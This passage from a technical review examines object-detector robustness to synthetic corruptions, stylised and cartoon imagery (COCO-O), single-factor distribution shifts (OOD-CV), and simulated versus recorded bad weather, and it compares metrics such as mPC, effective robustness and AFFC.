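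More recent measurements broadly support this account. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each corruption changes COCO images. Converted to root mean square error, their figures run from about 51 at the lowest severity to 66 at the highest for fog, and from about 11 to 17 for pixelation. Yet *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the text-prompted detector Grounding DINO scored 44.2 AP on COCO-C under fog and 5.3 under pixelation. Impulse noise is a less clear example than Michaelis and colleagues suggest, because its error on COCO is smaller than that of fog at the first four severities but larger at the fifth.

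*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) describes a similar pattern. YOLO models trained on COCO performed well under brightness changes and mild blur, but badly under noise and strong blur. Models trained on a small set of tool images performed better under blur, apparently because the tools kept their overall shape and colour.

Structural similarity, an index that takes local patterns into account and equals 1 for identical pictures, predicted the damage only a little better. Its correlation with rPC was 0.48.

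The severity levels are an equally rough guide. Becker and colleagues found that level 3 Gaussian blur in one software library changes an image about as much as level 1 in the library based on ImageNet-C. Even within the ImageNet-C family, the level 3 saturation change is weaker than level 2. So saying that a detector "survives severity 3" means little without naming the corruption and the software.

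They also identified elastic transformation as an exception to the rule that the old labels stay correct, because it moves parts of the picture but not the boxes. Some of the apparent loss in performance under this corruption is therefore labelling error, as when an image generator moves a hand but the box stays in place.

### Training on stylised images

If detectors rely too much on fine texture, training them on pictures with misleading texture might help. Michaelis and colleagues tried this with style transfer, which keeps the layout of a photograph but repaints it in the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original photographs, on the stylised versions, and on both together.

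| Training images | PASCAL clean / mPC | COCO clean / mPC | Cityscapes clean / mPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised only | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both the original images and their stylised copies raised the mPC by 16% on PASCAL, 12% on COCO and 41% on Cityscapes. Scores on clean images fell by 1.7 points on COCO and barely changed on the other two datasets. The copies double the training set, so the detector also trained for longer, but longer training alone would probably have raised the clean scores too. The method also helped somewhat on real photographs taken in snow or at night and on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes.

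The stylised-only row is another example of how rPC can be misleading. On COCO, this detector has the highest rPC of the three, at 65.6%, but it performs worst on both corrupted and clean images. It loses few points under corruption because its clean score is already low.

Stylising only the backbone's pre-training images gave smaller gains. The best such version raised the COCO mPC of an older form of Faster R-CNN from 15.5 to 16.2.

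### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent results for small and medium-sized detectors look much like those of 2019. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report these scores on COCO and COCO-C:

| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Points lost | Corrupted / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 47% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.5 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 47% |
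| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

YOLOv8s has by far the highest score on corrupted images in this table, but it loses as many points to corruption as the older detectors do. The Faster R-CNN here scores slightly lower on corrupted images than the one Michaelis and colleagues tested, despite a higher clean score. Differences of a point or so between papers may therefore come from the setup.

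Yang and colleagues then tried to train detectors to lose less accuracy on corrupted images. Early in training, their method finds the half of the filters in the backbone's first stage whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with flipped or rearranged copies of them. YOLOv8s's score rose from 25.5 to 27.0 on corrupted images but fell from 46.1 to 45.0 on clean ones, and Faster R-CNN gained only 0.7.

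Detectors that take text prompts are trained on far more varied data, but corruption still lowers their accuracy. Grounding DINO averaged 20.6 AP across the 15 corruptions of COCO-C. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports an average of 34.0 for another such detector, YOLO-World, on PASCAL-C at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with scores ranging from 73.6 under brightness changes to 8.9 under pixelation. Studies of this type often use only the highest severity, so these averages shouldn't be compared directly with an mPC over all five severity levels.

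Both papers are about test-time adaptation, in which a detector adjusts some of its parameters to incoming images without labels. *VLOD-TTA* raised Grounding DINO's average from 20.6 to 26.2, but it also raised the processing time from 211 to 532 milliseconds per image, which would be a serious drawback in a vehicle or beside a saw blade.

Large transformer backbones have brought the clearest progress. Pathak and colleagues compared three versions of GLEE, a text-prompted detector, under pixelation. The version with a ResNet backbone fell from 55.0 to 28.4 AP, while the versions with large transformers fell from 60.4 to 41.9 (Swin-L) and from 62.0 to 52.8 (EVA-02). The loss shrank from 27 points to 9, much more than the higher clean scores alone would explain. Across the detectors they studied, those with similar backbones were similarly robust, while the amount of pre-training data and the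 text prompts mattered little. This agrees with what Michaelis and colleagues found about backbones seven years earlier. The GLEE scores are not COCO-C scores, however, because Pathak and colleagues used their own set of degradations.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 61 detectors and takes each one's worst score across the flat and depth-based corruptions at severity 3. Detectors with higher clean scores generally had higher worst scores too. Transformer backbones did better than most convolutional ones, and the number of parameters mattered only moderately. But every detector's worst score was very low, because nearly all failed under depth-based fog and motion blur. An average would have hidden these failures, since most of the other corruptions were far less damaging.

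A detector may also fail in use without warning. On a badly degraded image, it may draw no boxes at all, so its output is the same as for an empty scene. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found that three YOLO models and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, all declined in a similar way as severity rose.

### What a corrupted photograph leaves unchanged

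All 75 corrupted copies of a photograph show the same objects in the same poses and places. If the original shows a bare hand on a saw table, so does every copy. A detector could therefore have an rPC of 100% and still miss a gloved hand, a person lying in the road or a cow on a beach. Corruption also affects the object and its background together, so a fall in AP doesn't show whether the detector was relying on the object or the background.

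The weather group covers only some of the effects of real weather. The standard fog does not vary with distance, and the snow falls across the image without settling on roads or car roofs. The 15 corruptions do not include rain, although spatter, one of the four development corruptions, resembles drops on a lens. The benchmark also applies one corruption at a time, whereas images taken on a wet night may combine darkness, noise, blur and reflections.

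## Tests on collected photographs and drawings

Researchers can also search the internet for pictures of unusual scenes and label them by hand. Unlike corrupted copies, these pictures can show objects with a new shape, material or setting, and are free of distortions from editing software. However, other things usually change along with the factor of interest, as with photographs of gloved hands from another workshop.

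### Building COCO-O

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 pictures with 26,624 labelled objects. They kept COCO's 80 classes, so a detector trained on COCO can run on the new pictures without changes. The pictures belong to six domains, which the researchers ordered by how much of an object's detail survives. The last column of the table shows the AP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

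| Domain | Contents | Images | Objects | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Photographs in rain, snow or fog | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 |
| Painting | Mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 |
| Handmade | Origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | Drawings on skin | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | Line drawings without colour or texture | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 |

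This detector scores 37.4 on ordinary COCO images and averages 16.4 over the six domains, a loss of about 56%. Its scores fall in exactly the order that the researchers chose, but this isn't true of every detector, since Faster R-CNN with a stronger backbone, PVTv2-B2, scores higher on sketches (16.3) than on tattoos (13.0). Tattoos are also hard for newer designs. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that a version of RT-DETR lost about 69% of its ordinary score on them.

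Mao and colleagues searched for COCO-O's pictures by combining a domain with a class, as in "cartoon + dog". Most results showed one large, centred dog, so they added more classes to the search ("cartoon + dog + car"), much as Lin and colleagues had done for COCO. Some combinations, such as "fog + bowl + tv", returned very few pictures, so they tried several search engines for these. COCO-O still has about 5% more single-object pictures than COCO, but deleting some of them barely changed the scores.

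They decided against synthetic images because software has trouble giving an object a new pose or shape, and because it leaves noise and other artefacts that real pictures don't have. The damage that LANCE did to objects in its edited photographs suggests that the worry about artefacts was justified.

Another problem with collected pictures is deciding which detections are correct. COCO-O labels characters from *The Powerpuff Girls* and *Dora the Explorer* as people, and most detectors fail on them. A photo-search tool should probably find these characters when a user searches for people. But a car should not brake for a pedestrian painted on the side of a bus, even though COCO-O would count that detection as correct. For a safety system, the weather score is therefore more relevant than the average over all six domains.

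### Effective robustness

To compare detectors with different COCO scores, Mao and colleagues adapted the effective robustness measure that Taori and colleagues used for classifiers. They fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45, which gives

$$\mathrm{ER}=\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}.$$

An effective robustness of zero is normal for an older detector, but it means the detector keeps only 45% of its COCO score.

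Faster R-CNN's effective robustness is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4. EVA, a detector built on a vision model with about a billion parameters, scores 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness is 57.8 − 0.45 × 64.2, or about +28.9.

EVA's value depends on extending the line well beyond the data, because none of the 11 detectors scores above 51.6 on COCO. This hardly matters for EVA, which keeps 90% of its COCO score. It matters more when differences are small, so a gap of half a point between two detectors probably means little.

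### Backbones, DETR and pre-training

Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors. In one set of experiments, they started with a Faster R-CNN whose effective robustness was −0.4 and replaced one part at a time. The best of four alternative heads raised effective robustness to +0.6. One alternative neck raised it to −0.1 and another lowered it to −2.0. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with PVTv2-B2 had the largest effect, raising it to +4.3 and adding 8.5 points on COCO-O. The backbone was also the most important part in the corruption tests of Michaelis and colleagues.

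The benefit doesn't seem to come from a transformer backbone alone. Swin-T, a small transformer, reached +1.9, while ResNet-101, a deeper version of the original convolutional network, reached +1.4.

Two detectors from the DETR family did worse on COCO-O than their COCO scores predict. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, which gives an effective robustness of −1.8. The figure for Deformable DETR, a later version, is −1.5. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned object queries, or its rule for matching each object to a single prediction, depend too heavily on the training data, but they regard the cause as unresolved.

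This finding is not a reason to avoid DETR-style detectors in general, because any disadvantage of the design is small compared with the effect of the backbone and the data. Both of these models used a ResNet-50 backbone, and DETR still scored slightly higher on COCO-O than the Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. In the same study, DETA, a DETR-style detector with a large Swin backbone and extra training data, reached +20.2.

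Large-scale pre-training helped most. The clearest example is GLIP-L, which learned from a large collection of images and text to match phrases to image regions. Among 53 strong detectors, it ranked 25th on COCO with a score of 51.4 but third on COCO-O with 48.0. EfficientDet-D5 scored almost the same on COCO, 51.2, but 28.5 on COCO-O.

More data did not always help this much. Pre-training the whole Faster R-CNN on Objects365, a large detection dataset, raised its COCO score by 4.7 points but its effective robustness by only 0.7. Pre-training just the backbone on a larger version of ImageNet raised the COCO score by 1.5 points and effective robustness by 1.6. Longer training on COCO improved COCO scores without clearly improving robustness, which could mean that the detectors were fitting COCO's style more closely.

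### Scores since 2025

The best detectors now lose little or nothing on COCO-O. The table includes three older detectors for comparison. The values in the last column are calculated from the published scores using the formula above, so they can differ by 0.1 from those in the papers.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
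| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| YOLOEv8-L | 45.4 | 19.8 | −0.6 |
| YOLO-Worldv2.1-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | +6.6 |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.6 |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | +25.0 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.9 |

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision backbone with 7 billion parameters. A small DETR-style detector trained on top of the frozen backbone scores slightly higher on COCO-O than on COCO. In *GramLoop* (2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues raised the COCO-O score from 66.3 to 66.5 by running three of the backbone's 40 layers two extra times on each image. This roughly doubled the processing time, to 5.35 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

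COCO-O pictures contain about four objects on average and COCO pictures about seven, so COCO-O may be the easier set for a detector that has no trouble with the style. Such a detector could therefore score higher on COCO-O than on COCO even if cartoons are no easier to recognise than photographs. If COCO-O is the easier set in this respect, the gap between the two scores understates how much the change of style hurts weaker detectors.

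Small, fast detectors vary far more. *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 that accept text prompts. YOLOEv8-L, YOLO-Worldv2.1-L and OV-DEIM-L have COCO scores within 0.6 points of one another, but their COCO-O scores differ by up to 23.5 points, so an engineer could not tell from COCO scores alone which one copes with unfamiliar pictures. All three learned detection from the same data, so the most likely explanations for the gap are the backbone, its pre-training and the design of the detector.

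### Had the models seen such pictures before?

Mao and colleagues caution that large models may do well on COCO-O because their training data included similar pictures. COCO consists of photographs, so a detector trained only on COCO has not been trained on cartoons. A large web collection probably includes many cartoons, and it might even include some of the pictures in COCO-O, which also came from the web.

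If the model learned from other cartoons, it can really detect cartoon dogs, and a user may not care how it learned. But its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a change missing from its training data, such as sawdust on a hand. If the model trained on the test pictures themselves, even its cartoon score could be too high.

Extra training data seems to account for much of the progress. Among the detectors trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet set, the highest effective robustness Mao and colleagues found was +7.9, compared with +28.9 for EVA. EVA is also a larger model, so data may not explain the whole gap.

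Narrow training can also reduce robustness. *SAM 3* (2025) lists two versions of OWLv2, a detector that also accepts text prompts. One was trained partly on LVIS, which adds new labels to COCO's photographs. It scores 7.9 points higher than the other on COCO (46.1 against 38.2) but 18.5 points lower on COCO-O (23.9 against 42.4). The two versions may differ in other ways, but we would expect these scores if training on COCO's photographs had made the detector worse on other kinds of images.

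Researchers can check training data for copies of test images, but these checks are often incomplete. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlapped with their test sets from the data they used to train RT-DETR-World. However, they did not check the pre-training data for the detector's frozen backbone, which comes from the DINOv3 family, whose pre-training used up to 1.7 billion images.

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for models like SAM 3, whose developers report scores obtained without training on COCO. The formula uses COCO as the familiar set and COCO-O as the unfamiliar one, but both are unfamiliar to SAM 3.

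### OOD-CV: one factor at a time

COCO-O shows that a detector has trouble with cartoons but not which feature causes the trouble. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to collect pictures that differ from the training images in only one respect. They considered five factors, which they call nuisances: the object's shape, pose, texture and context, and the weather.

The researchers searched for phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then discarded pictures in which more than one factor was unusual. They labelled 2,632 pictures covering ten classes, including cars, chairs and boats, and spent about 15 minutes on each. Three people also removed training images that looked too much like the test pictures. For shape and pose, the researchers split an existing dataset so that the shapes and poses in the test images never appeared in training.

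They then tested Faster R-CNN on each factor alone and on combinations with an unusual shape or pose. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Other unusual factor | Ordinary shape and pose | Unusual shape | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Texture | 56.3 | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Weather | 50.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| Context | 35.6 | 24.3 | 26.1 |

Unusual context lowered the score by 37.0 points, far more than weather (21.9), texture (16.3), shape (11.0) or pose (10.2). This suggests that the detector relied heavily on an object's surroundings, so an engineer could look for training pictures with more varied backgrounds. A single score for all the unusual pictures would not have shown which kind of change lowered the score most.

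Zhao and colleagues contrast this result with that of an image classifier, which lost only 6.5 points under unusual context. They conclude that the two tasks rely on different visual cues. But they cropped each picture to the object's box before giving it to the classifier, which removed most of the context, so the comparison can't show whether classifiers depend less on context than detectors do.

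Some combinations of factors lower the detection score by more than the sum of their separate effects, which tests of single factors miss. An unusual shape lowered the score by 11.0 points and unusual weather by 21.9, a sum of about 33, but the two together lowered it by 41.9. Weather and pose together also lowered it by about 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Context and shape together lowered it by 48.3 points, almost exactly the sum, although a detector that has already fallen to 35.6 has less room to fall further.

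The context effect looks smaller in a larger version of the dataset. In *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the number of collected pictures rose to 7,983, and Faster R-CNN fell from 40.6 mAP to 27.0 under unusual context and 28.3 under unusual weather. As a share of the ordinary score, the loss from weather was about 30% in both versions, but the loss from context shrank from 51% to 33%. The new pictures may be less extreme, or the change may come from the scoring, since the first version used the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. The later paper's text still gives the loss from context as 37%, apparently carried over from the first paper, which doesn't match its results table.

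The separation of factors also depends on the judgement of the people who sorted the pictures. A motorbike in a living room, for example, has an unusual context, but the photographer probably also stood closer than usual and used indoor light. The first version averages only 52 pictures per factor and class, so a few mixed cases could noticeably change a result.

### What a cartoon dog changes

The mixing of factors is much worse in COCO-O. A cartoon dog may have flat colours instead of fur, an oversized head, a black outline and a drawn street behind it. If a detector misses the dog, one or several of these differences could be responsible. More cartoons would give a more precise estimate of how often the detector fails on them, but wouldn't separate the causes, because the same differences would appear together in the new pictures.

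Separating the effects of an object's appearance from those of its background would require pictures that cartoonists rarely make, such as a photographed dog on a drawn street and a drawn dog on a photographed one. If the detector missed only the drawn dog, the cause would be the dog's appearance, and if it missed only the photographed dog, the cause would be the drawn street.

Detectors with almost the same loss on COCO-O can have quite different weaknesses. *ContextShift* (2026) reports that five detectors lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP on COCO-O. When the researchers changed the objects' context in a controlled way, missed objects per image rose by 23.5% for the least affected detector and 71.8% for the most affected.

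## Tests in bad weather and poor light

COCO-O includes photographs taken in rain, snow and fog, but nobody measured how thick the fog was or photographed the same streets on a clear day. Research on driving allows closer comparisons, using bad weather that is recorded from a car, added to clear photographs, or rendered in a simulator.

A recording made in bad weather captures everything the weather does to a scene, including wet roads and drops on the lens, but the tester can't control how thick the fog is. Adding fog to a clear photograph keeps the street and traffic the same, so the tester can compare scores for the same cars with and without fog. A simulator gives even more control, but its images don't look like photographs. In *CrowdSim2* (2023), four YOLO detectors tested in simulated sun, rain, fog and snow detected people slightly better in sun.

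### Adding fog to a clear photograph

Fog blocks part of the light coming from each object. It also scatters daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil called airlight over the image. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard model of both effects:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+L\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}.$$

Here $R(x)$ is the colour of pixel $x$ in the clear photograph, $I(x)$ is its colour in fog, $L$ is the airlight, and $t(x)$ is the fraction of light that gets through. As in depth-based fog corruptions, this fraction depends on the distance $\ell(x)$ and the fog thickness $\beta$. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, or $2.996/\beta$. Fog by definition cuts visibility to less than 1 km, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.003 per metre.

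Suppose visibility is 150 m, which makes $\beta$ about 0.02. A dark car with a pixel value of 40 stands in front of a wall with a value of 130, both about 50 m away, and the airlight is 200. Then $t=e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so the car becomes 0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × 200, or about 141, and the wall becomes about 174. The difference between them shrinks from 90 to 33, and at 150 m it would be less than 5.

The hard part of adding fog to a photograph is finding the distance to every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues used Cityscapes, which has two views of each street from a pair of cameras. Matching the views gives a depth map with errors and holes. To repair it, they divided each photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, fitted a plane to every patch with enough reliable depths, and copied these planes to similar patches nearby that lacked them. They then converted depth to distance from the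 camera. Depth in driving datasets usually means distance from the image plane, according to *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019). A tree with a depth of 100 m that stands 30 degrees to one side is 115 m from the camera. They called the resulting dataset Foggy Cityscapes, and it has 550 carefully refined images and 20,000 others.

In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) used a neural network to estimate distance from a single photograph, so they didn't need a second camera. They also changed the colour of the fog. Airlight in more than 2,000 real foggy photographs was almost neutral grey, whereas methods that sample it from a clear sky can tint the fog blue.

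The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and the airlight is constant across the scene, which is generally true only by day. It also leaves out camera noise. *SynFog* (2024) adds this noise to simulated fog and uses the images to train a network that removes fog from photographs. Detection on real foggy scenes from Zurich then reached 71.5 mAP, compared with 69.5 when the training images had no noise.

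### Adding rain and snow

Distant raindrops act like thin fog. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) gives the fraction of light that gets through as $e^{-0.312R^{0.67}d}$, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and $d$ is the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm per hour, 65% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera, compared with only 14% in fog with 150 m visibility.

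Nearby drops appear as streaks. A particle simulator calculates the path that each drop larger than 1 mm travels while the shutter is open. The software then picks a matching streak from a database, adjusts its brightness to match the light the drop would gather from the scene, and blends it into the photograph.

These steps don't make the road look wet, so Tremblay and colleagues trained an image-translation network on separate collections of clear and rainy photographs. The network adds reflections and dark clouds, but it also blurs the whole picture and gives no control over the amount of rain. They therefore tried applying the network first and then drawing the streaks on top. When 67 people rated the realism of the rain, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.77 for real photographs, 0.68 for the network alone, 0.52 for the combination and 0.44 for the physical model alone.

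A full snow model must include settled snow as well as falling snow, because settled snow changes the colour of the road and hides its markings.

### Raising the severity until the detector fails

Because software can add weather in small steps, a tester can look for the point at which a detector stops working. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, begin with a clear image and note the object that the detector recognises best. They then add fog, for example, in steps of 2.5% of the maximum strength. The detector fails when it gives the object a different class or when its box no longer overlaps the original box enough. The strength at which this first happens is the image's first failure coefficient. The average over all images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC):

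$$\mathrm{AFFC}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i))\not\approx M(x)\,\}.$$

In this formula, $T$ is the set of test images, $\phi(x,i)$ is image $x$ with weather of strength $i$ between 0 and 1, and $M$ is the detector's output. If the detector fails on three images at strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, the AFFC is 0.5. An image on which the detector never fails counts as 1.

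Pettersen and Zhu tested four models on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They don't say which detector they used from Detectron2, a software library that contains many.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
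| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

mPC averages AP over fixed severities, so it needs the true labels for every object. AFFC instead uses the detector's own output on the clear image as the reference, so it never counts a detector as failing if it calls a van a person at every strength. AFFC also follows only the best-recognised object in each image, which is probably not the distant pedestrian that the detector loses first.

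The coefficient also ignores recovery. If a detector fails at 10% fog but works again at 15%, its coefficient is still 0.10, whereas mPC would include the later success. This probably affects the snow results, where every model's confidence fell sharply at the first 2.5% step and then climbed gradually. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this pattern to the software that adds the snow.

AFFC is expressed as a weather strength, which could help engineers define an operational design domain. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that Faster R-CNN should be expected to fail above 70% fog. But 70% is an average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the failure points follow a bell curve, about one image in six fails before the fog reaches 52%. A safe limit would have to be based on these early failures. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that engineers would also have to convert the percentage into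 metres of visibility before a vehicle could use it.

### Detectors on recorded weather

*Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues, 2021) tests YOLOv3 on camera images and PointPillars on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The test data are real recordings from three driving datasets. The paper reports mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for cars and pedestrians.

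| Dataset | Camera, day | Camera, night | LiDAR, day | LiDAR, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 66.8 | 41.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| Waymo | 35.5 | 21.9 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| A*3D | 68.9 | 36.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |

The camera detector scored between 38% and 47% lower at night than in daytime. On A*3D, its AP for pedestrians fell from 55.5 to 19.5, even though about a quarter of the training images were taken at night.

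The LiDAR detector, whose sensor emits its own light, scored slightly higher at night than by day. This suggests that the camera detector did worse at night mainly because of the darkness, rather than because the night recordings contained harder scenes, such as ones with more distant cars or more people half hidden behind cars. However, different scenes could be difficult for the two detectors.

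Rain lowered the scores less. On nuScenes, the camera detector scored 60.2 in rain, 10% below its daytime score. On Waymo, its AP for cars fell by 23%, from 42.1 to 32.5, but the test used only 199 rainy images.

Tremblay and colleagues found a much larger loss on nuScenes, where real rain roughly halved YOLOv2's mAP (from 32.5 to 16.3 according to the text of their paper, but from 24.7 to 11.1 according to the table). They trained their detector on driving images without rain, whereas nearly a quarter of YOLOv3's training images were rainy. This could explain much of the difference, but the detectors and test images also differed.

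In a more recent study, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, all taken in clear weather during the day. They then tested the detectors on ACDC, which contains street scenes recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the percentage of mAP lost in each condition, again at an IoU of 0.5. Mahin and colleagues count any improvement as a loss of zero.

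| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Weather Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 | 0.69 |

The Weather Robustness Index is the average mAP over the four ACDC conditions divided by the clear mAP. Like rPC, it can rank a less accurate detector higher. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, but YOLO11m scores higher in every condition. DETR's low clear score suggests that the learning rate shared by all five detectors didn't suit it, so its low index is weak evidence against its design.

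Buses and trucks account for much of the loss at night. mAP gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, but the night set contains only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. If we average only cars and people, YOLO11m's loss falls from 54% to 27% at night and from 24% to 14% in rain, but rises from zero to 5% in fog.

Mahin and colleagues also measured how closely each detector's confidence scores matched the share of its boxes that were correct. This measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it does not account for people the detector misses. YOLO11m's scores were slightly more reliable at night, with an average mismatch of 0.014 compared with 0.021 in clear weather, but it found only 36% of the people at night, compared with 55% in clear daylight.

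A detector with a fixed confidence threshold can also miss more objects than its developers intended. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Taylor, Picón and Dhakal used clear daytime images from BDD100K to set a threshold at which a detector should miss no more than 20% of the objects per image on average. At the same threshold, YOLOv8x missed between 28% and 36% at night. New thresholds chosen for night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a car that braked for all of them would be unusable.

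### What else changes with the weather

Fog seemed to do almost no harm to the detectors, which is hard to believe. Faster R-CNN even scored higher in fog (about 60.0) than in clear weather (55.9). Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so the foggy scenes were probably easier in other ways. The clear test images from BDD100K contain about 11 cars each, and the foggy ACDC images contain about four. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets in fog, and the detectors in the *CrowdSim2* test did worse as scenes became more crowded. Emptier streets could therefore hide some of the harm that fog does.

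ACDC and BDD100K also differ in location and camera. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded the *ACDC* images in Switzerland, while BDD100K comes from the United States. They mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. The size of the rain set is unclear, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 images and the 2021 description of ACDC lists 1,000.

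ACDC allows a fairer comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match every bad-weather image to a clear one from nearly the same spot. Testing detectors on both sets of images would remove the difference in location, though the cars and people would still differ.

BDD100K has relatively few foggy images, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). Weather labels are also often coarse. Those in nuScenes record that it rained but not how hard. Tremblay and colleagues found these labels unreliable, so they checked each image's time and location against historical weather records and kept only the images for which the two sources agreed. The remaining rainy images show dark skies and drops on the lens but no visible falling rain, so a test on them doesn't measure the effect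 of the streaks that the physical model draws.

Annotators also miss objects in fog. If they can't see a pedestrian, they don't add a label, so a detector isn't penalized for missing that person. ACDC's annotators first labelled only what they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used the matching clear image and the original video to add more labels. The process took an average of 3.3 hours per image, partly because they labelled every pixel.

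Simulated fog keeps all the labels from the clear photograph, including those for objects the fog has hidden. With 50 m visibility, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera. A difference of 90 grey levels between the car and the wall behind it shrinks to about 0.2, which an ordinary image file can't record. No detector could find this car, but the test would still count it as a missed detection.

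### Simulated against recorded weather

Mirza and colleagues also added simulated fog and rain to KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in clear conditions, using software from Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 77.5 to 69.0 in simulated rain, an 11% loss, close to the 10% loss in real rain on nuScenes. The match could be a coincidence, since the streets and cameras differ and nobody measured how hard it rained in the nuScenes recordings.

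Simulated fog on KITTI cut the score to 34.2, a loss of 56%, while the real fog in ACDC seemed to have almost no effect. Some of this difference probably comes from the labels on hidden objects and from the emptier streets in ACDC. The simulated fog may also have been much thicker, since one of the example images shows visibility of only 20 m.

If simulated fog affects a detector as real fog does, training on it should improve detection in real fog. Mohamed and Huang tested this with Faster R-CNN on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. A detector trained on clear images scored 6.5 mAP, one trained on simulated fog of a single thickness scored 6.3, and one trained on several thicknesses scored 5.9. These scores are so low that the change of dataset probably reduced them more than the fog did. Training on real images from Seeing Through Fog gave 25.5 mAP on a held-out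 part of that dataset.

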